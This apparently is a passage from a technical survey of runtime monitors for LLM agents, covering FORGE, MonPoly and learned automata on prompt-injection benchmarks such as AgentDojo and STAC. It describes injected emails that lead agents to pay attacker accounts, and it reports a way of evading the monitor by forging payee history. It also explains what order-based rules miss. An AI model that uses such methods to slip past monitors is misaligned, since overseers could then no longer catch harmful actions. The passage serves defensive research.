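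Datalog can check nesting even without identifiers if the facts include the order of events. Each rule of the grammar for well-nested logs becomes a recursive Datalog rule that identifies well-nested stretches of the log. An end event is a violation if the stretch between it and an earlier start event of a different kind is well-nested. But a log of 1,000 events has about 500,000 possible stretches, so this method could need far more memory than a stack.

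On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues first defended the agent by repeating the user's request in the prompt, and 14.1 percent of attacks still succeeded. Adding FORGE lowered this to 0.9 percent, but also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 84 to 63 percent. On customer service tasks, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. Whole tasks sometimes took much longer, by up to 104 percent in one experiment, partly because the agent kept interacting with the model after a blocked action.

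Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE enforces its policy if it intercepts every relevant action and records events and dependencies correctly. Ferrando's AgenticRV depends on similar conditions. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the policy, which a language model may introduce when it translates rules from English.

| Monitor | What it stores | Parent-child property |
| --- | --- | --- |
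| AgentSpec | the pending call, for some rules also earlier events | any depth if the request includes the number of open subtasks |
| Dang's automaton | one state | up to a fixed depth |
| Sapien | states and variables | up to a fixed depth, unless holes can nest |
| AgentLTL | all calls so far | any depth, with identifiers |
| Agent-C | all calls so far | any depth, with identifiers, but every task must also end |
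| MonPoly | values the formula still needs | any depth, with identifiers |
| FORGE | a graph of all events | any depth |

These designs use automata, stored logs, tables and graphs rather than a stack, which can raise false alarms when subtasks run in parallel.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Even a monitor with enough memory can be useless if the log leaves out information it needs. Kekatos and colleagues showed this by applying MonPoly to recorded runs from existing benchmarks. They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one type of risky action. The table gives the results for AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o.

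| Action that needs approval | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deleting or cancelling | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| switching off a protection | 0% | 0% |
| paying or transferring money | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| sending or sharing data | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| changing settings or controlling devices | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| any of these | 70.1% | 29.3% |

Together, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. With so few harmless runs, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 22 to 38 percent. MonPoly also flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8 percent) from STAC, a benchmark in which a chain of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. Two other monitors, one formally verified, flagged the same 347.

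The false alarms come from the logs, not from MonPoly. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user writes one message at the start and can't approve anything later. Every risky action therefore breaks its rule, and as Kekatos and colleagues point out, a list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. Only six of the STAC attacks contain an approval. Neither benchmark records times, so rules with deadlines can't be tested on them.

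Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, where the agent has to ask before changing anything. In 52.5 percent of them, the user gave permission before a change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so they couldn't use it to measure attack detection.

MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second and used at most 14 megabytes of memory. We can infer little from this about how much memory it would need for delegated tasks, because 347 of the STAC log's 357 entries raised an alarm, so the monitor had at most ten approvals to store.

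### When the history matters

Some AgentDojo runs contain enough information for a more precise rule. In one pair of banking runs, the agent uses the same sequence of tools to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The payee appears among the past transactions in the harmless run, but in the attack the payee's account number appears only in an email. A monitor that stores the known payees can therefore tell the two runs apart.

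With this rule, the monitor flagged 24 percent of harmless banking runs for a transfer, down from 44 percent, and 70 percent of successful attacks, down from 79 percent. The monitor's memory now grows with the number of payees, so a finite-state monitor can't check the rule for an unlimited set of account numbers.

An attacker can also manipulate the history a monitor stores. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run that made the attacker's account look like a known payee. This stopped the alarm in 94 percent of the banking runs. They then changed the rule to trust only payees returned by the agent's own lookups. After that, none of the added lines worked, and the monitor flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before.

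The new rule is a simple form of call-return matching, since it pairs each lookup with its result. The result comes directly after the lookup, so the monitor needs to store only one outstanding call instead of a stack. If lookups ran in parallel, the monitor would need a table of outstanding calls. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get past the rule.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their five general rules are suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions. They stress that they measured alarms on old logs, not how an agent would react to a blocked call. About 29 percent of the STAC attacks are harmful only because of what a text says, which no rule about the order of calls can detect.

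### Twelve fields, but no parent

Kekatos and colleagues propose that each event in future logs record twelve fields. Seven give the time, the actor, the tool, the action, its object, the recipient and the source. The other five identify the approval and the session, describe the system's state before and after the event, and show whether the data comes from a trusted domain. These fields would let a monitor check approvals, deadlines and the origin of data. But none identifies a task's parent, and the schema doesn't require an event when a task ends.

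A developer could record delegation by convention, with "start" or "end" as the action and the task's identifier as the object. The log still wouldn't identify each task's parent, so a correct parallel run could look the same as a premature end. The session identifier can show that R runs in its own session, but not which session started it. A `parent_id` field and a compulsory end event would be enough for the table of open tasks. OpenTelemetry's spans already have the equivalent of both.

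### What a small automaton can hide

One result seems to suggest that agents rarely need more than a small finite-state monitor. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata with 7 to 43 states each from twelve public datasets of agent runs, including code repair, web browsing and customer service. According to the conference abstract, these automata replay new runs with a fitness of at least 0.997. Fitness is the share of a log's events that the automaton can follow, averaged over all logs.

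The automaton has one state for each type of event, plus a start state. It therefore remembers only the type of the last event. It permits the next event if that pair appeared consecutively in the training runs, though the construction drops most pairs that appeared only once.

Suppose the training runs are well-nested logs of P, T and R with no depth limit, and every pair that can occur in such logs appears often enough. The automaton then has seven states and 33 transitions:

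- At the start, any of the three start events may come first.
- After a start event, any task may start or the same kind of task may end, which gives four possibilities for each kind.
- After an end event, all six events are possible.

This automaton can follow every well-nested log to the end, however deep the nesting, so its fitness is 1. It also catches the faulty example log, because -T can never come directly after +R. But it accepts this log, in which P ends while T is still open:

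+P +T +R -R -P

Each pair of neighbours also occurs in a correct log. The last pair, for instance, occurs whenever P delegates R directly. High fitness therefore shows that the automaton accepts normal runs, but not that it rejects faulty ones. A single-state automaton that permits everything also has a fitness of 1.

Cho and colleagues therefore also tested their automata on artificial logs. On the datasets they used, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of shuffled real sequences. Shuffling usually creates pairs of adjacent entries that never occur in normal runs, so shuffled sequences are much easier to detect than a task that is still open. A test for nesting errors would need faulty logs in which every adjacent pair also occurs in normal runs, like the log above.

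For the same reason, the fitness figures can't show whether any of the twelve datasets contains nested delegation. The automaton's events come from the role, tool name or command in each message and include no link to a parent task. If some runs contained nested subtasks, the automaton couldn't check whether they ended in the right order.

Cho and colleagues claim only to recover which event follows which, not the process that produced the runs, since no method can reliably identify that process from observed runs alone. They use the automata mainly for prediction. Statistics about the states an agent passes through helped predict whether it would fail, scoring up to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On customer service tasks from τ²-bench, one automaton built from the runs of four language models could follow all the runs of each model. This suggests that the tools and instructions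 determine the order of an agent's steps more than the choice of model does.
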